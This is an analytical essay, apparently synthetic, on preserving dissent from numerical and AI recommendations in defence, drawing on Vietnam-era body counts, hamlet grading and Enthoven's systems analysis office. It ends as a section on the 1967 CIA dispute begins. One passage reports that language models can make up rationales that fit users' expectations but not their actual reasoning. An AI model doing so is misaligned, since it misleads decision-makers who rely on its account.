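# Preserving the capacity to dissent from quantitative and AI recommendations in national security

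## What it means to dissent from a quantitative recommendation

A quantitative recommendation is advice based on numbers or expressed as numbers, such as a score, probability, ranking or count. Governments have used such advice in defence planning for decades. In the United States it became well established in 1961, when Robert McNamara took over the Pentagon and brought in systems analysis, which compares policy options by explicitly estimating what each costs and achieves. Later came decision-support systems, software that analyses data and offers estimates, rankings or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) dates the first of these systems to the 1970s. Early ones relied on intricate decision trees, but developers now increasingly train them on data. This can make dissent harder, because a trained model may not contain a specific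 rule that a sceptic can read and object to, as a hand-written system does.

Even very good numerical advice can be badly wrong, and the person who notices the error may not be the one who makes the decision. The problem for an institution is to keep its staff able to disagree, and make sure they are heard, without severely slowing every decision.

Military AI decision support systems in late 2026 do roughly four things. They combine data from many sensors and reports into one picture, as the US military's Maven Smart System does for more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). They nominate targets. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes a ranked list in which each entry carries a confidence level and an estimate of collateral damage. They draft courses of action. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI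 collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental tool meant to cut this work from days or hours to seconds, and DefenseScoop (2025) reported on a system for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific that drafts whole operations plans and wargames the alternatives. Finally, they make forecasts. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists early warning of war and forecasts of political instability and of a plan's odds of success among the uses that vendors and officials have proposed, and it treats this group with the most suspicion.

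### From raw data to a decision

A hypothetical case shows where a dissenter can challenge a quantitative recommendation. An adversary masses troops near an ally's border. A decision-support system estimates probabilities for each of three responses and ranks them by the chance of a withdrawal minus the chance of a clash.

| Response | Adversary withdraws within 30 days | Armed clash | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
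| Move forces forward | 72% | 12% | 60 |
| Warn in private and keep watching | 64% | 5% | 59 |
| Wait | 45% | 4% | 41 |

The first step is collection. Martin's *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over observation and interpretation to a service that can look where they cannot. The minister in this case has seen no troops, so a doubter can ask what the sensors missed. Probasco and colleagues point out that some adversaries hide or deceive better than others, and that a single sensor can flood the data with reports from one area. Perhaps satellites pass over the adversary's rail yards every day but its fuel depots only once a week. The vehicle count would then be reliable and the fuel estimate close to a guess, though both would enter the system as numbers.

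Next, someone chooses what to count. The system starts from an order of battle, which is an estimate of the enemy's forces by type, strength and organisation, and its designers have defined success as withdrawal within 30 days. An army that withdraws in time but returns five months later still counts as a success. The doubter can therefore accept every figure in the table and still object that the system measures the wrong thing. This complaint has a long history in American war-making, above all over the body counts of Vietnam.

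Third, a dissenter can question the model. Suppose the designers found 70 past mobilisations. In 25 of them the defender moved forces forward, and the adversary withdrew 18 times, or 72 per cent. In another 25 the defender warned in private, and the adversary withdrew 16 times, or 64 per cent. The gap between the first and second options is only two cases. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 72 per cent runs from about 52 to 86 per cent, which easily includes the 64. Governments may also have moved forces forward mainly when they already expected the adversary to back down, in which case the 72 per cent reflects their good judgement of when to deploy and is little evidence that deployment itself works. And the past cases may not resemble this one. Probasco and colleagues illustrate that problem with software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A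 version trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

The score subtracts the percentage for a clash from the percentage for a withdrawal, which treats a clash as exactly as bad as a withdrawal is good. Few ministers would agree to that if asked. If a clash weighs more than about 1.14 times as much as a withdrawal, the private warning moves to the top (at a weight of two, it leads by 54 to 48). The weight in the formula is a political judgement that data cannot settle.

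For the briefing, a staff officer turns the table into a slide that reads "Move forward: 72% chance of success" and leaves out the column for clashes. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways of wording a forecast of unrest. One gives a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. The other reports that unrest followed within a set number of weeks in 90 per cent of cases with the same indicators. The second wording prompts the listener to ask which cases were counted and how many there were. When a language model writes the briefing, its prose also makes the recommendation more persuasive. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), also from the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much credit. Probasco and colleagues add that such a model can make up a rationale that fits what the user expects but has little to do with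 how it reached its answer.

The last stage is the decision. By now the minister is choosing among three options, none of which is an offer of talks through a neutral country. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's central complaint about military decision support is that it structures the range of choices before a human is involved. A doubter at this stage can challenge the list of options or the assumption that anyone has to choose today. Waiting for events will not settle the argument. Even when an estimate of 72 per cent is sound, the predicted outcome fails to occur about 28 times in 100, so a single result cannot prove whether the dissenter was right.

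### Dissent and the acts that resemble it

Dissent is reasoned disagreement that someone inside an institution presents to its decision-makers. Suppose an analyst who follows the adversary's railways sees that no field hospitals have moved with the troops. She concludes that the troop movement is an exercise and writes to the minister's office to explain why. Her dissent does not change who makes the decision.

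In an override, the minister uses her own authority to set the recommendation aside. She may do so without having heard any dissent. A veto is a power to block, with or without reasons. For example, an ally can refuse the use of airfields that the plan requires. If the analyst finds that the software counted one train twice and logs the fault so that engineers can fix it, she has filed an error report. Probasco and colleagues want military units to appoint AI safety officers who would document such incidents much as safety officers report mishaps. The proposal is sensible, but a fault log has no obvious place for a complaint about a system that works as its designers intended, such as an objection to the 30-day definition of success.

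Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected lawbreaking or serious misconduct, usually to a body with power to investigate, such as an inspector general. An analyst who merely thinks the minister is about to make a mistake has no such misconduct to disclose. Leaking means passing information to outsiders without permission, whatever the motive. People move between these categories. An analyst whose memo gets no response may later call a journalist, so even an unsympathetic ministry has a reason to want dissent to work.

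Institutions also organise disagreement. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or an estimate, often from the adversary's point of view. A devil's advocate is a person assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. A dissent channel is a formal way for staff to send disagreement to senior officials without going through their immediate superiors.

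### What a dissenter needs

From here on, "the capacity to dissent" means having four things: independent information, the skill and time to judge, a protected route for objecting, and someone with a duty to answer. In the railway analyst's case, dissent would fail if any one of these were missing.

Suppose first that she has no independent information. Her only view of the railways is the fused picture on the system's own screen, which leaves out field hospitals because no one thought to include them. She may feel uneasy, but she has no evidence to put in a memo. Consolidating software makes this more likely. The Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, as Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Having one system is more convenient, but it may leave analysts fewer separate places to check a figure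 unless they can still access the underlying sources.

She might instead have the hospital data but lack the time, or the training, to interpret them. The recommendation might reach her at 14:00, with the minister deciding at 14:10. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) covers a tool whose selling point is that kind of speed. An approval step that lasts ten seconds still formally counts as human approval, but witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to secure control as AI shortens the time left to intervene, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

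In a third version she has the evidence and the time, but the last colleague who contradicted the front office lost his security clearance, so she keeps quiet. From outside, her office looks the same as one where everyone agrees. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that a campaign of firings and clearance revocations is teaching American intelligence staff to keep quiet for the same reason.

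The last version is the easiest to overlook. She writes the memo, nobody punishes her, and the minister's staff file it without replying. She has used her right to speak, but the decision proceeds as if she had not. A duty to answer requires a named person to say in writing which of her points they accept and why they reject the rest, though nobody has to agree with her.

### Why a good adviser is hard to contradict

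People who work with machine advice can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is relying on the advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. It may come partly from expecting machines to be flawless, which *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers as a reason people often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid.

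The evidence suggests that automation bias gets worse as systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) explain that checking takes effort, so people sensibly check less when an adviser has a good record, and then miss its rare mistakes. They asked 193 people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice that was reliable either 65 or 90 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw in detail how the aid had calculated its scores. This detail removed the tendency to reject good advice from the weaker aid, but it did not reduce the uncritical acceptance of bad advice from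 the stronger one. The participants were mostly students at a simulated task, so the result may not carry over to a defence staff, but it is plausible that an explanation does little for someone who has stopped checking the advice. Seniority does not offer much protection either. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* notes that researchers have observed this slackening in both experts and novices.

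When a system is more accurate than an analyst, it will also usually be right when the two disagree. Suppose the system answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and the analyst 70 per cent, with independent errors. In 100 questions they will disagree 34 times, and the system will be right in 27 of those cases and the analyst in 7. A superior who knows only that the two disagree does well to back the system, and will be correct about four times in five. If the system were right only 65 per cent of the time, the same analyst would be right in more than half of the disagreements. Her accuracy is the same in both cases, but her opinion alone is weaker evidence against the more accurate system.

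More dissent is not always better. In the same example, if the institution deferred to the analyst at every disagreement, its accuracy would fall from 90 per cent to her 70. If it ignored her, its accuracy would stay at 90. If it could tell her 7 good objections from her 27 bad ones, which it could do only by examining her reasons and evidence, its accuracy would reach 97. These figures assume that the analyst's errors are independent of the machine's. An analyst who works from the same data as the machine will tend to make the same mistakes, and so raise fewer good objections.

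Needless disagreement can kill people too. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. More often, disagreement does harm by delaying a decision. Probasco and colleagues recall General Colin Powell's rule of thumb that a commander needs at least 40 per cent of the relevant information to decide, but will probably decide too late if he waits for more than 70 per cent. Taking a day to answer an objection may be worthwhile when a ministry is choosing next year's force posture, but when troops are at the border, it may then be too late for the private warning to work.

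## Vietnam records: the war's measures and the analysts who doubted them

American forces fought in South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, a communist insurgency, and the regular army of North Vietnam. Their headquarters in Saigon, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), judged progress largely by numbers. The US government has since declassified many of the papers in which officials argued over those numbers, so the record of dissent from quantitative advice is unusually full. The papers partly support the popular story that McNamara's analysts trusted their figures and drowned out anyone who knew better, but they also include a 1967 study in which the Pentagon's own systems analysts used figures to argue that the war's main strategy could not work.

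### Attrition and the crossover point

In a conventional war, commanders can often follow their progress on a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) contrasts Vietnam with Normandy in 1944, where American officers could count the troops ashore and the ground they had taken. Vietnam had no front line, and holding ground was little evidence of progress, so the US military command in Vietnam (MACV) needed other measures.

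At a summit in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, MACV's commander, his goals for the year. Some concerned the population, such as raising the share of people who lived in secure areas. Another was to wear down enemy forces as fast as they could put men into the field. According to Daddis, Westmoreland put this goal first because he thought he had to break up the large enemy units before anyone could secure the villages. This strategy of attrition aimed at the crossover point, where the enemy loses soldiers faster than it can replace them.

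Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, shows what counted as success under this strategy. Eighteen American and three South Vietnamese battalions hunted a Viet Cong division near the Cambodian border, and aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. On 6 November the Americans counted 170 enemy casualties, with one American killed and 23 wounded. The general in charge was very pleased, but Daddis calls the gains short-lived, since much of the Viet Cong's strength lay in its political organisation in the villages.

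The crossover point would come when the enemy's losses overtook its gains. Losses were the killed, those who died of wounds or could no longer fight, prisoners and defectors. Gains were recruits in the South and soldiers who infiltrated from the North. Around the start of 1967 Robert Komer, a White House adviser, suspected that losses had already overtaken gains. *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers (the Defense Department's secret history of the war), notes that even he did not sound completely convinced.

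He had reason to be careful, because much of the loss figure came from assumptions. Thayer (1975), in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*, reprints a February 1967 reassessment of the enemy's average weekly losses in 1966. The body count was 1,070 a week. Analysts had been adding 50 per cent to it for men who died of wounds or never returned to duty, and an intelligence conference cut this to 35 per cent. The conference also found that the figure for prisoners included everyone troops had detained, even innocent civilians, and it dropped an assumption that there was one unrecorded deserter for every recorded defector. Estimated losses fell by 24 per cent, from about 2,280 a week to 1,730, although the body count did not change.

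The same analysts later compiled a table, which they called crude, of losses and gains in the enemy's combat units. These units lost about 44,900 men in 1966 but still grew from 92,300 to 112,900, so they must have taken in some 65,500 newcomers. On those figures, the crossover point was a long way off. But estimated strength fell by 13,000 in the last three months of the year, and an official who looked only at that quarter could easily have concluded that attrition was working. The strength estimates were also unreliable, and in 1967 MACV and the CIA fought bitterly over them.

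### How soldiers made a body count

After a fight, American troops were supposed to search the ground, count the enemy dead and report the number up the chain of command. MACV totaled the reports and added an allowance for men who would die later or never fight again. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war, puts this allowance at 28 for every 100 known dead at first and 35 by 1967. The official count of enemy killed in 1966 was 55,524.

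McNamara's analysts knew this number was weak. In an article Thayer reprints, they listed the obstacles to an accurate count. The enemy worked hard to carry away its dead, jungle and swamp hid many of the rest, and snipers could make a search too dangerous. Artillery and bombers killed people in places nobody could search. Officers also came under strong pressure to estimate, and perhaps to exaggerate, when an honest count would have made a battle look like a failure.

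Norman Schwarzkopf, who later led American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, commanded a battalion in Vietnam. *The War in Numbers* quotes him as saying that callers would radio him after a battle to ask for his body count. When he said he did not know, they would tell him to make one up, and he would eventually give a figure such as 250 to get rid of them.

Officers had good reason to go along with this, because a low body count hurt their chances of promotion. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, adds that field commands generally lasted only six or twelve months. Building support for a local government takes far longer, so the body count was the one measure a commander could reliably raise before his superiors evaluated him. According to the obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), Kinnard, who ran operations analysis for part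 of MACV in 1966 and 1967, once overheard a colonel explain to a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, and the general answered that brigade commanders were not hard to find.

In the best-known case, Major General Julian Ewell's division reported 10,899 enemy dead in Operation Speedy Express but captured only 748 weapons, a ratio of almost 15 bodies to each weapon. That ratio is hard to explain unless many of the dead were unarmed, though survivors may have carried some weapons off. According to Askonas, officials working on pacification were furious because the operation had undone years of their work. Ewell then received a promotion and a larger command.

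Kinnard retired as a brigadier general, became a political scientist, and surveyed his former colleagues in 1974. According to Jones (2026), Kinnard sent 60 questions to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. About 64 per cent, or roughly 111, replied. Of these, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, which compares enemy deaths with friendly ones, a misleading way to estimate progress. One general called the false reporting a blot on the Army's honour.

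The survey has limits. The generals were looking back on a war that was going badly, and some may have found it convenient to blame a statistic. Of those who replied, 61 per cent reported frequent inflation, but that share would fall to about 39 per cent of all the generals surveyed if everyone who did not reply thought the counts were honest. Even 39 per cent would be remarkable, because the generals' own units had been judged by these counts. Kinnard's results show that many senior officers doubted the figures but reveal little about how many said so during the war.

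The total body count may have been fairly accurate. *The War in Numbers* argues that fewer than half of communist soldiers' deaths happened where anyone could count them, and that these uncounted deaths roughly balanced the invented ones. Askonas puts the error in American estimates at no more than 15 or 20 per cent. But even if the two large errors canceled out in the national total, they did not cancel out in each battalion's report, so a general who used the counts to decide which tactics worked, or which colonel deserved a brigade, was still relying on bad information.

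### How the Hamlet Evaluation System graded villages

MACV used the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. The system's first report covered 11,830 hamlets at the end of January 1967. Each month, the American adviser in a district rated every hamlet on 18 indicators, half about security and half about development, such as schooling and health care. He gave each indicator a letter from A to E, and a computer converted the letters to numbers and averaged them into one grade for the hamlet. An A meant the government had essentially eliminated the insurgents, and a B or C meant it had reasonably secure control. Insurgents had a significant presence at night in D hamlets and dominated E hamlets after dark. A separate category, VC, covered hamlets under open enemy control.

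Averaging a hamlet's scores into a single letter could hide poor security that a sceptic would want to know about. Suppose a hamlet had a new school and a good clinic, but insurgents came in most nights to collect taxes. An adviser might give it a B on all nine development indicators and a D on all nine security indicators. The average is a C, so the hamlet would count as reasonably secure. RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that two factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation that the system's items had in common. The long form therefore mostly measured two things about each hamlet, which the single letter combined.

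In 1970 MACV revised the method so that advisers answered multiple-choice questions about conditions they could observe, and the computer calculated the grade using fixed rules. This made it harder for an adviser to decide on a C and fill in the form to match, and it made grades from different districts easier to compare. But the answers still came from people with an interest in good results, who could slant an answer as easily as a letter grade.

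The table gives the results from *The War in Numbers*, with percentages calculated from its counts. The last column covers hamlets, most of which nobody had evaluated that month.

| Date | Graded A, B or C | Share of graded hamlets | Under enemy control | Ungraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 4,700 | 40% | 3,880 | not listed |
| January 1968 | 5,331 | 45% | 3,838 | 916 |
| May 1968 | 4,679 | 40% | 4,002 | 1,160 |
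| January 1969 | 6,851 | 60% | 2,850 | 1,668 |
| January 1970 | 9,174 | 81% | 599 | not listed |

Security improved after May 1968, but by less than it appears. In January 1969, 60 per cent of graded hamlets were rated reasonably secure, but only 53 per cent of all hamlets were. In 1970 fewer than 4 per cent of hamlets had an A, because the government had chosen to establish limited control in as many places as it could. The change of method may also explain part of the last jump. The grades described a hamlet's current state and were a poor guide to what the enemy would do next. The reasonably secure share had risen from 40 to 45 per cent during 1967, just before the Tet Offensive, the communists' nationwide attack of early 1968.

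The system also missed some hamlets. If the Viet Cong held a community so firmly that it had no government administration, the South Vietnamese authorities might not list it as a hamlet, which left it out of the count of enemy villages. Americans found hundreds of missing hamlets in the months after the first report and added them. The larger problem, according to *The War in Numbers*, was that the Vietnamese and American officers who could influence the grades often stood to benefit in their careers from better ones. The chapter still describes the hamlet grades as more realistic than either the body count or MACV's estimates of enemy strength.

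### How the figures displaced judgment

Officials are often accused of giving less weight to doubts that came without numbers, and the best archival evidence for this concerns the enemy's ability to avoid battle. In October 1965 General William DePuy said in a briefing that the more often search-and-destroy operations succeeded, the less often the Viet Cong would stand and fight. Other senior officers observed that the enemy faded into the jungle when it faced a superior force, and MACV admitted as much to McNamara. Yet MACV was criticized in a May 1967 memo, reproduced in *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*, for leaving this fact out of its calculations of how many troops it needed. The commanders had known about the problem for at least 19 months. The memo does not show whether they left it out because nobody had quantified it or because it undermined their request for more men.

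Analysts could be rebuffed even when they had numbers to support them. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau circulated a memo that used the same kinds of figures McNamara relied on to argue that the war showed unfavourable trends. He was furious, and according to *The War in Numbers* he asked Rusk to make sure that nothing like it happened again. By December McNamara himself admitted that the war was going badly. The bureau had independent analysts and the right kind of evidence, but it had presented an unwelcome conclusion on a subject that belonged to another department.

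People also kept quiet to protect their careers. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes a general who told Kinnard that many commanders had filed false reports "to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command. Another general never trusted the reports of one of his division commanders. But HistoryNet reports that General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer that he neither knew nor much cared what his division's body count was. Weyand later became the Army's chief of staff, so indifference to the count did not always ruin a career, though it was safer for a division commander with a strong reputation than for a captain.

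A target could also keep people from acting on what they knew. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. A Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols recalled that his crews then went where the boats were densest, because they could search many quickly, and spent less effort where they were more likely to find the enemy. The crews had the relevant local knowledge, but the monthly total of searches did not reflect it.

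Adding up the reports discarded much more information. MACV required a written account of every significant operation. Pentagon analysts reviewed 77 of these accounts from 1966 and found 9,458 enemy casualties. For 5,858 of them, the text did not explain clearly enough how the casualty had occurred. The soldiers who had been there presumably knew whether they had walked into an ambush, but Washington often received the number of dead without learning how the fight had happened.

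MACV's attempt to check the body count had a similar flaw. Its staff studied 70 captured documents, such as account books and food records, to estimate what share of an enemy unit died each month. They treated every document as though it covered one month. One recorded 67 deaths over six months in a unit of 596, a monthly rate of about 1.9 per cent, but MACV's method made it 11.2 per cent. MACV estimated about 58,000 deaths for 1966, reassuringly close to the official 55,524. The analysts whose critique Thayer reprints corrected the periods and used a revised order of battle, which lowered the estimate to about 44,000. They had little confidence in that figure either, since the documents may not have been typical. Still, a reader could have spotted MACV's mistake by checking the individual documents, but not from the average alone.

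### Did systems analysis silence dissent?

These episodes show people misusing numbers, but they do not show that using systems analysis prevented dissent. The Systems Analysis office itself dissented from a military request for troops. The office's head, the economist Alain Enthoven, had come to the Pentagon from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its early work for the Air Force. In March 1967 MACV asked for more troops. It described 85,800 as the minimum and 200,000 as the best number, and the larger increase would have brought the American force to about 670,000. Enthoven's staff thought the request rested on a false idea of how the war worked, and in May they published their reasons in a paper, "The Strategy of Attrition".

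In the paper, the analysts asked who decides when a battle takes place. More American units should produce more enemy losses if those units could find the enemy and force it to fight. But if the enemy usually chose whether to fight, it could hold its losses at whatever level it could bear. The analysts used detailed narratives sponsored by the military services to classify 56 firefights from 1966, each involving at least a platoon, by how they had begun. Thayer reprints the results.

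| How the engagement began | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacks US troops as they land | 7 | 12.5% |
| Enemy attacks a US defensive position | 17 | 30.4% |
| Enemy ambushes or encircles a moving US unit | 13 | 23.2% |
| US unit is surprised by a dug-in enemy | 7 | 12.5% |
| US unit knowingly attacks a dug-in enemy | 3 | 5.4% |
| US unit ambushes a moving enemy | 5 | 8.9% |
| Chance meeting | 4 | 7.1% |

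The enemy knowingly stood and fought in 47 of the 56 fights (84 per cent), which make up the first five rows. In the first four rows, or 44 fights (79 per cent), it also had the advantage of surprise. The Americans ambushed the enemy only five times. The paper points out that the enemy usually lost the fights it chose, often badly. Controlling the timing still let it decide how many men to risk.

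The 56 engagements are a small sample, and they were not selected at random. They were fights that someone had chosen to write up in detail, and a writer may well prefer a dramatic ambush to a dull exchange of fire. The same result from a random sample of 56 would still support the argument, since the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 79 per cent would run from about 66 to 87 per cent.

The analysts therefore tried two other sources. The first was the set of 77 operation reports, in which they could attribute 3,215 enemy casualties to one side's initiative. Of these, 1,982, or 62 per cent, occurred where the enemy sought contact. Another 385 casualties came from causes that fitted neither group, such as air strikes, artillery and mines. These two sets, 3,600 casualties in all, made up only 38 per cent of the casualties in the reports. Depending on how the unexplained casualties happened,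 the enemy could have sought contact in as few as 21 per cent of all cases or as many as 83 per cent. This evidence alone is very weak, and the analysts were open about how much they could not classify.

The other source, an Army study of different battles from late 1965 and early 1966, was better. It had found that the enemy started 88 per cent of the fights and that 46 per cent began as enemy ambushes. The Army had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own lack of initiative, and its study reached almost the same result from different battles. This agreement is the strongest support for the paper's conclusion that attrition could not succeed if the enemy decided to avoid combat and the Americans kept the same tactics.

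In a draft memo dated 1 May 1967, Enthoven's office estimated what the requested troops would achieve. On the most optimistic assumptions, 200,000 more Americans would raise enemy losses to about 3,700 a week, some 400 more than the enemy could replace. At that rate, the United States would in theory wipe out the enemy in ten years. This estimate assumed that enemy losses would rise in proportion to American strength and that the unusually favourable kill ratio of early 1967 would last. With the average ratio of 1966, losses would reach only about 2,100 a week, less than two-thirds of what the enemy could sustain. Losses had also not kept pace with American strength during 1966, when American forces grew by 23 per cent and enemy losses by 13 per cent. The office expected that the enemy could hold its losses to about 2,000 a week however many troops the United States sent.

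On 4 May Enthoven sent McNamara the results on the 56 engagements. He wrote that the size of the American force had little effect on the rate of attrition. He said he was surprised that MACV had ignored this kind of information, and recommended that McNamara raise it in the discussion of troop levels.

His staff returned to the subject in September 1968, after the Tet Offensive had given them much more data. They compared monthly combat deaths with the level of activity on each side. Allied operations had little or no relationship to deaths, while the rate of enemy attacks accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in both American and enemy deaths. The correlation is suggestive, but it cannot show who controlled the fighting, because months with many enemy attacks are also months with many battles. The analysts called the statistics tentative when taken alone. They also estimated that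 the enemy could keep going for at least three more years at the loss rates of early 1968.

The analysts did not rely only on arithmetic. Much of the 1 May draft is about nationalism and American public opinion. It describes the war as a race between two horses, one being the growth of a workable South Vietnamese state and the other the loss of support in the United States, and it argues that more troops would speed up the wrong horse. The draft does not derive that judgment from any calculation, yet an appendix criticizes MACV's troop request for resting on "no known calculations" and on unquantified goals. The complaint was fair in this case, since MACV wanted a very large number of soldiers and had not explained what they would achieve. But a district adviser who felt uneasy and had no figures would have struggled to meet the same standard.

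In an interview recorded as he was preparing to leave office, Enthoven (1968), in *Oral History Transcript*, said that analysis serves judgment and does not replace it. His best example was a proposed defence against Soviet missiles. The Army had shown that the system would work well against the missiles projected in the official intelligence estimates. But those estimates assumed that the United States would build no such defence. Nobody had written this assumption down, and the Army had no motive to look for it. When analysts recalculated the results with a Soviet response, the defence was ineffective. In this case a quantitative method made dissent easier, because it let an outsider find an assumption and test how much the result depended on it. Enthoven was defending his own record, but the Vietnam papers support him on this point.

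### A monthly report that invited rebuttals

"The Strategy of Attrition" appeared in the *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*, which Enthoven's office issued 50 times between January 1967 and January 1972. About 350 copies of each issue went to the military services, the headquarters in Saigon and Hawaii, the State Department, the CIA, the White House staff and others. The first page carried a disclaimer that the report was not an official publication and did not necessarily reflect the views of the Secretary of Defense. This let the analysts publish conclusions that the Secretary had not approved.

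They also asked the people they criticised to reply, and printed the replies. An article in June 1967 compared long-range patrols with search-and-destroy missions, and rebuttals followed in July and August. The Army's comments on two articles of September 1968 appeared in October. MACV sent its own rebuttal to a study of whether a commander's experience affected his unit's battle deaths. Thayer, who edited the collected articles, says such replies sharpened the office's work and let other agencies point out its errors. Enthoven had needed to learn this habit. In 1961 he had advised McNamara against requiring the services to hand over all their studies, because he feared this would only put pressure on the people writing them. McNamara insisted on seeing the studies anyway and told his staff to keep them honest.

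In November 1968, 55 recipients answered a questionnaire about the report. Fifty-two found it useful and two did not. The last replied that it met no essential need at his headquarters, but asked to keep receiving seven copies. These results probably overstate the report's popularity, because people who return a questionnaire tend to be interested readers. In their comments, one official in the pacification programme asked for more rounded analyses and "fewer simplistic constructs", and the Army's command in Vietnam welcomed signs that the analysts were paying more attention to factors they could not quantify.

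Some recipients objected more to the report's circulation than to any particular article. They said it left readers with distorted impressions, and that sending it so widely implied that the Secretary of Defense accepted its contents. The complaint had some merit, because a busy official may still treat a Pentagon document as Pentagon policy despite a disclaimer on the first page. But restricting the report to people who already agreed with it, or to a few senior officials, would have removed most of its value as a check on the command.

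The office had the skill and time to judge, and it could reach top officials without going through MACV. Its information was only partly independent, since most of its data came from the military whose strategy it was questioning. It could ask for an answer but not require one, so MACV might send a rebuttal about patrols without addressing the argument about attrition.

### What the office could not change

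Enthoven's staff could not alter the strategy, mostly because their role was limited rather than because their evidence was weak. They reviewed how many soldiers, aircraft and missiles the services needed, but commanders decided how to use their soldiers. Enthoven said in 1968 that the analytical approach hardly reached military operations, and that he wanted to extend it there. The office could argue against sending another 200,000 troops, but it had no authority to tell Westmoreland to stop search-and-destroy missions or to record who had started each fight.

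Enthoven's influence also depended on McNamara's support alone. He thought the services would have gone around him if they had believed the new methods were his idea and not McNamara's. His staff had made few friends. American Heritage's *Why Military Can't Get Figures Right* mentions their youth, their occasional lack of tact and their uncongenial methods. An override therefore had to come from McNamara or the President, and Enthoven was asking McNamara to reverse his own instructions, since McNamara himself had set the goal of attrition at Honolulu.

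The outcome of the troop request is hard to credit to anyone in particular. *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments* describes the final decision under the heading "The Compromise--Slightly More of the Same". American troop strength in Vietnam was 485,600 at the end of 1967 and 536,100 a year later, well short of 670,000. The analysts had supplied arguments against a large increase, but President Johnson also had strong political reasons not to call up the reserves or draft many more men, as a much larger force would have required. The strategy continued, and more than a year later the office was still trying to persuade people that the enemy controlled its own losses.

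### What historians blame

Many critics have blamed McNamara and his methods. Kinnard lost faith in the war partly because of McNamara's demands for numerical signs of progress. Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of the book in which Enthoven later defended the Pentagon of those years, names the journalist David Halberstam and the former Air Force chief Curtis LeMay among McNamara's attackers, so the criticism came from left and right. The criticism is partly justified. McNamara did push for favourable statistics in the early 1960s, and in 1963 he tried to suppress dissent by reacting angrily to the State Department's memo. But *The War in Numbers* questions whether the military would have relied much less on statistics without him. Military briefings remained full of statistics long after he left.

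Askonas places more of the blame on incentives in the field. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Officers were judged by the body counts they reported, so they inflated them and sought fights that would raise them. He argues that the figures would have remained useful if MACV could have collected them in secret. These incentives explain the false reports better than McNamara's fondness for numbers does, and the generals' comments to Kinnard support this explanation. Komer, who ran the pacification programme, also looked for the cause in organisations. The subtitle of his *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (1972) refers to "institutional constraints" on American and South Vietnamese performance.

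A third explanation is that the United States lacked a strategy from which anyone could judge which numbers mattered. Daddis calls the idea that the Army measured its success by body counts alone an inaccurate simplification. MACV collected more than 180 measures, according to Askonas, who takes many of his details from Daddis's later book and so is not a fully independent source. Staff officers could nearly always find some figures that were improving, but without a clear account of how the war would be won, they had no good way to decide whether those figures outweighed the ones that were getting worse. Enthoven instead said that the Pentagon's disappointments had usually come from too little analysis.

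Better incentives would have made body counts more honest and spared people whom soldiers killed to raise their numbers, but they would not have made attrition work. The case that Enthoven's staff made against it in May 1967 would hold even if every battalion had reported its kills perfectly, because the enemy could still have avoided fighting when its losses grew too high. The generals who planned the war had been saying since 1965 that the enemy could do this.

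## Vietnam records: independent intelligence and the 1967 dispute over enemy numbers

When Enthoven's staff criticised the strategy of attrition, most of their data came from MACV, the command they were criticising. The Central Intelligence Agency was in a stronger position because it did not answer to the Pentagon and, by 1967, had its own estimate of enemy strength, about 200,000 higher than MACV's. Its analysts argued for that estimate for most of a year, but in September the official representing them in Saigon agreed to a count that excluded most of the additional 200,000.

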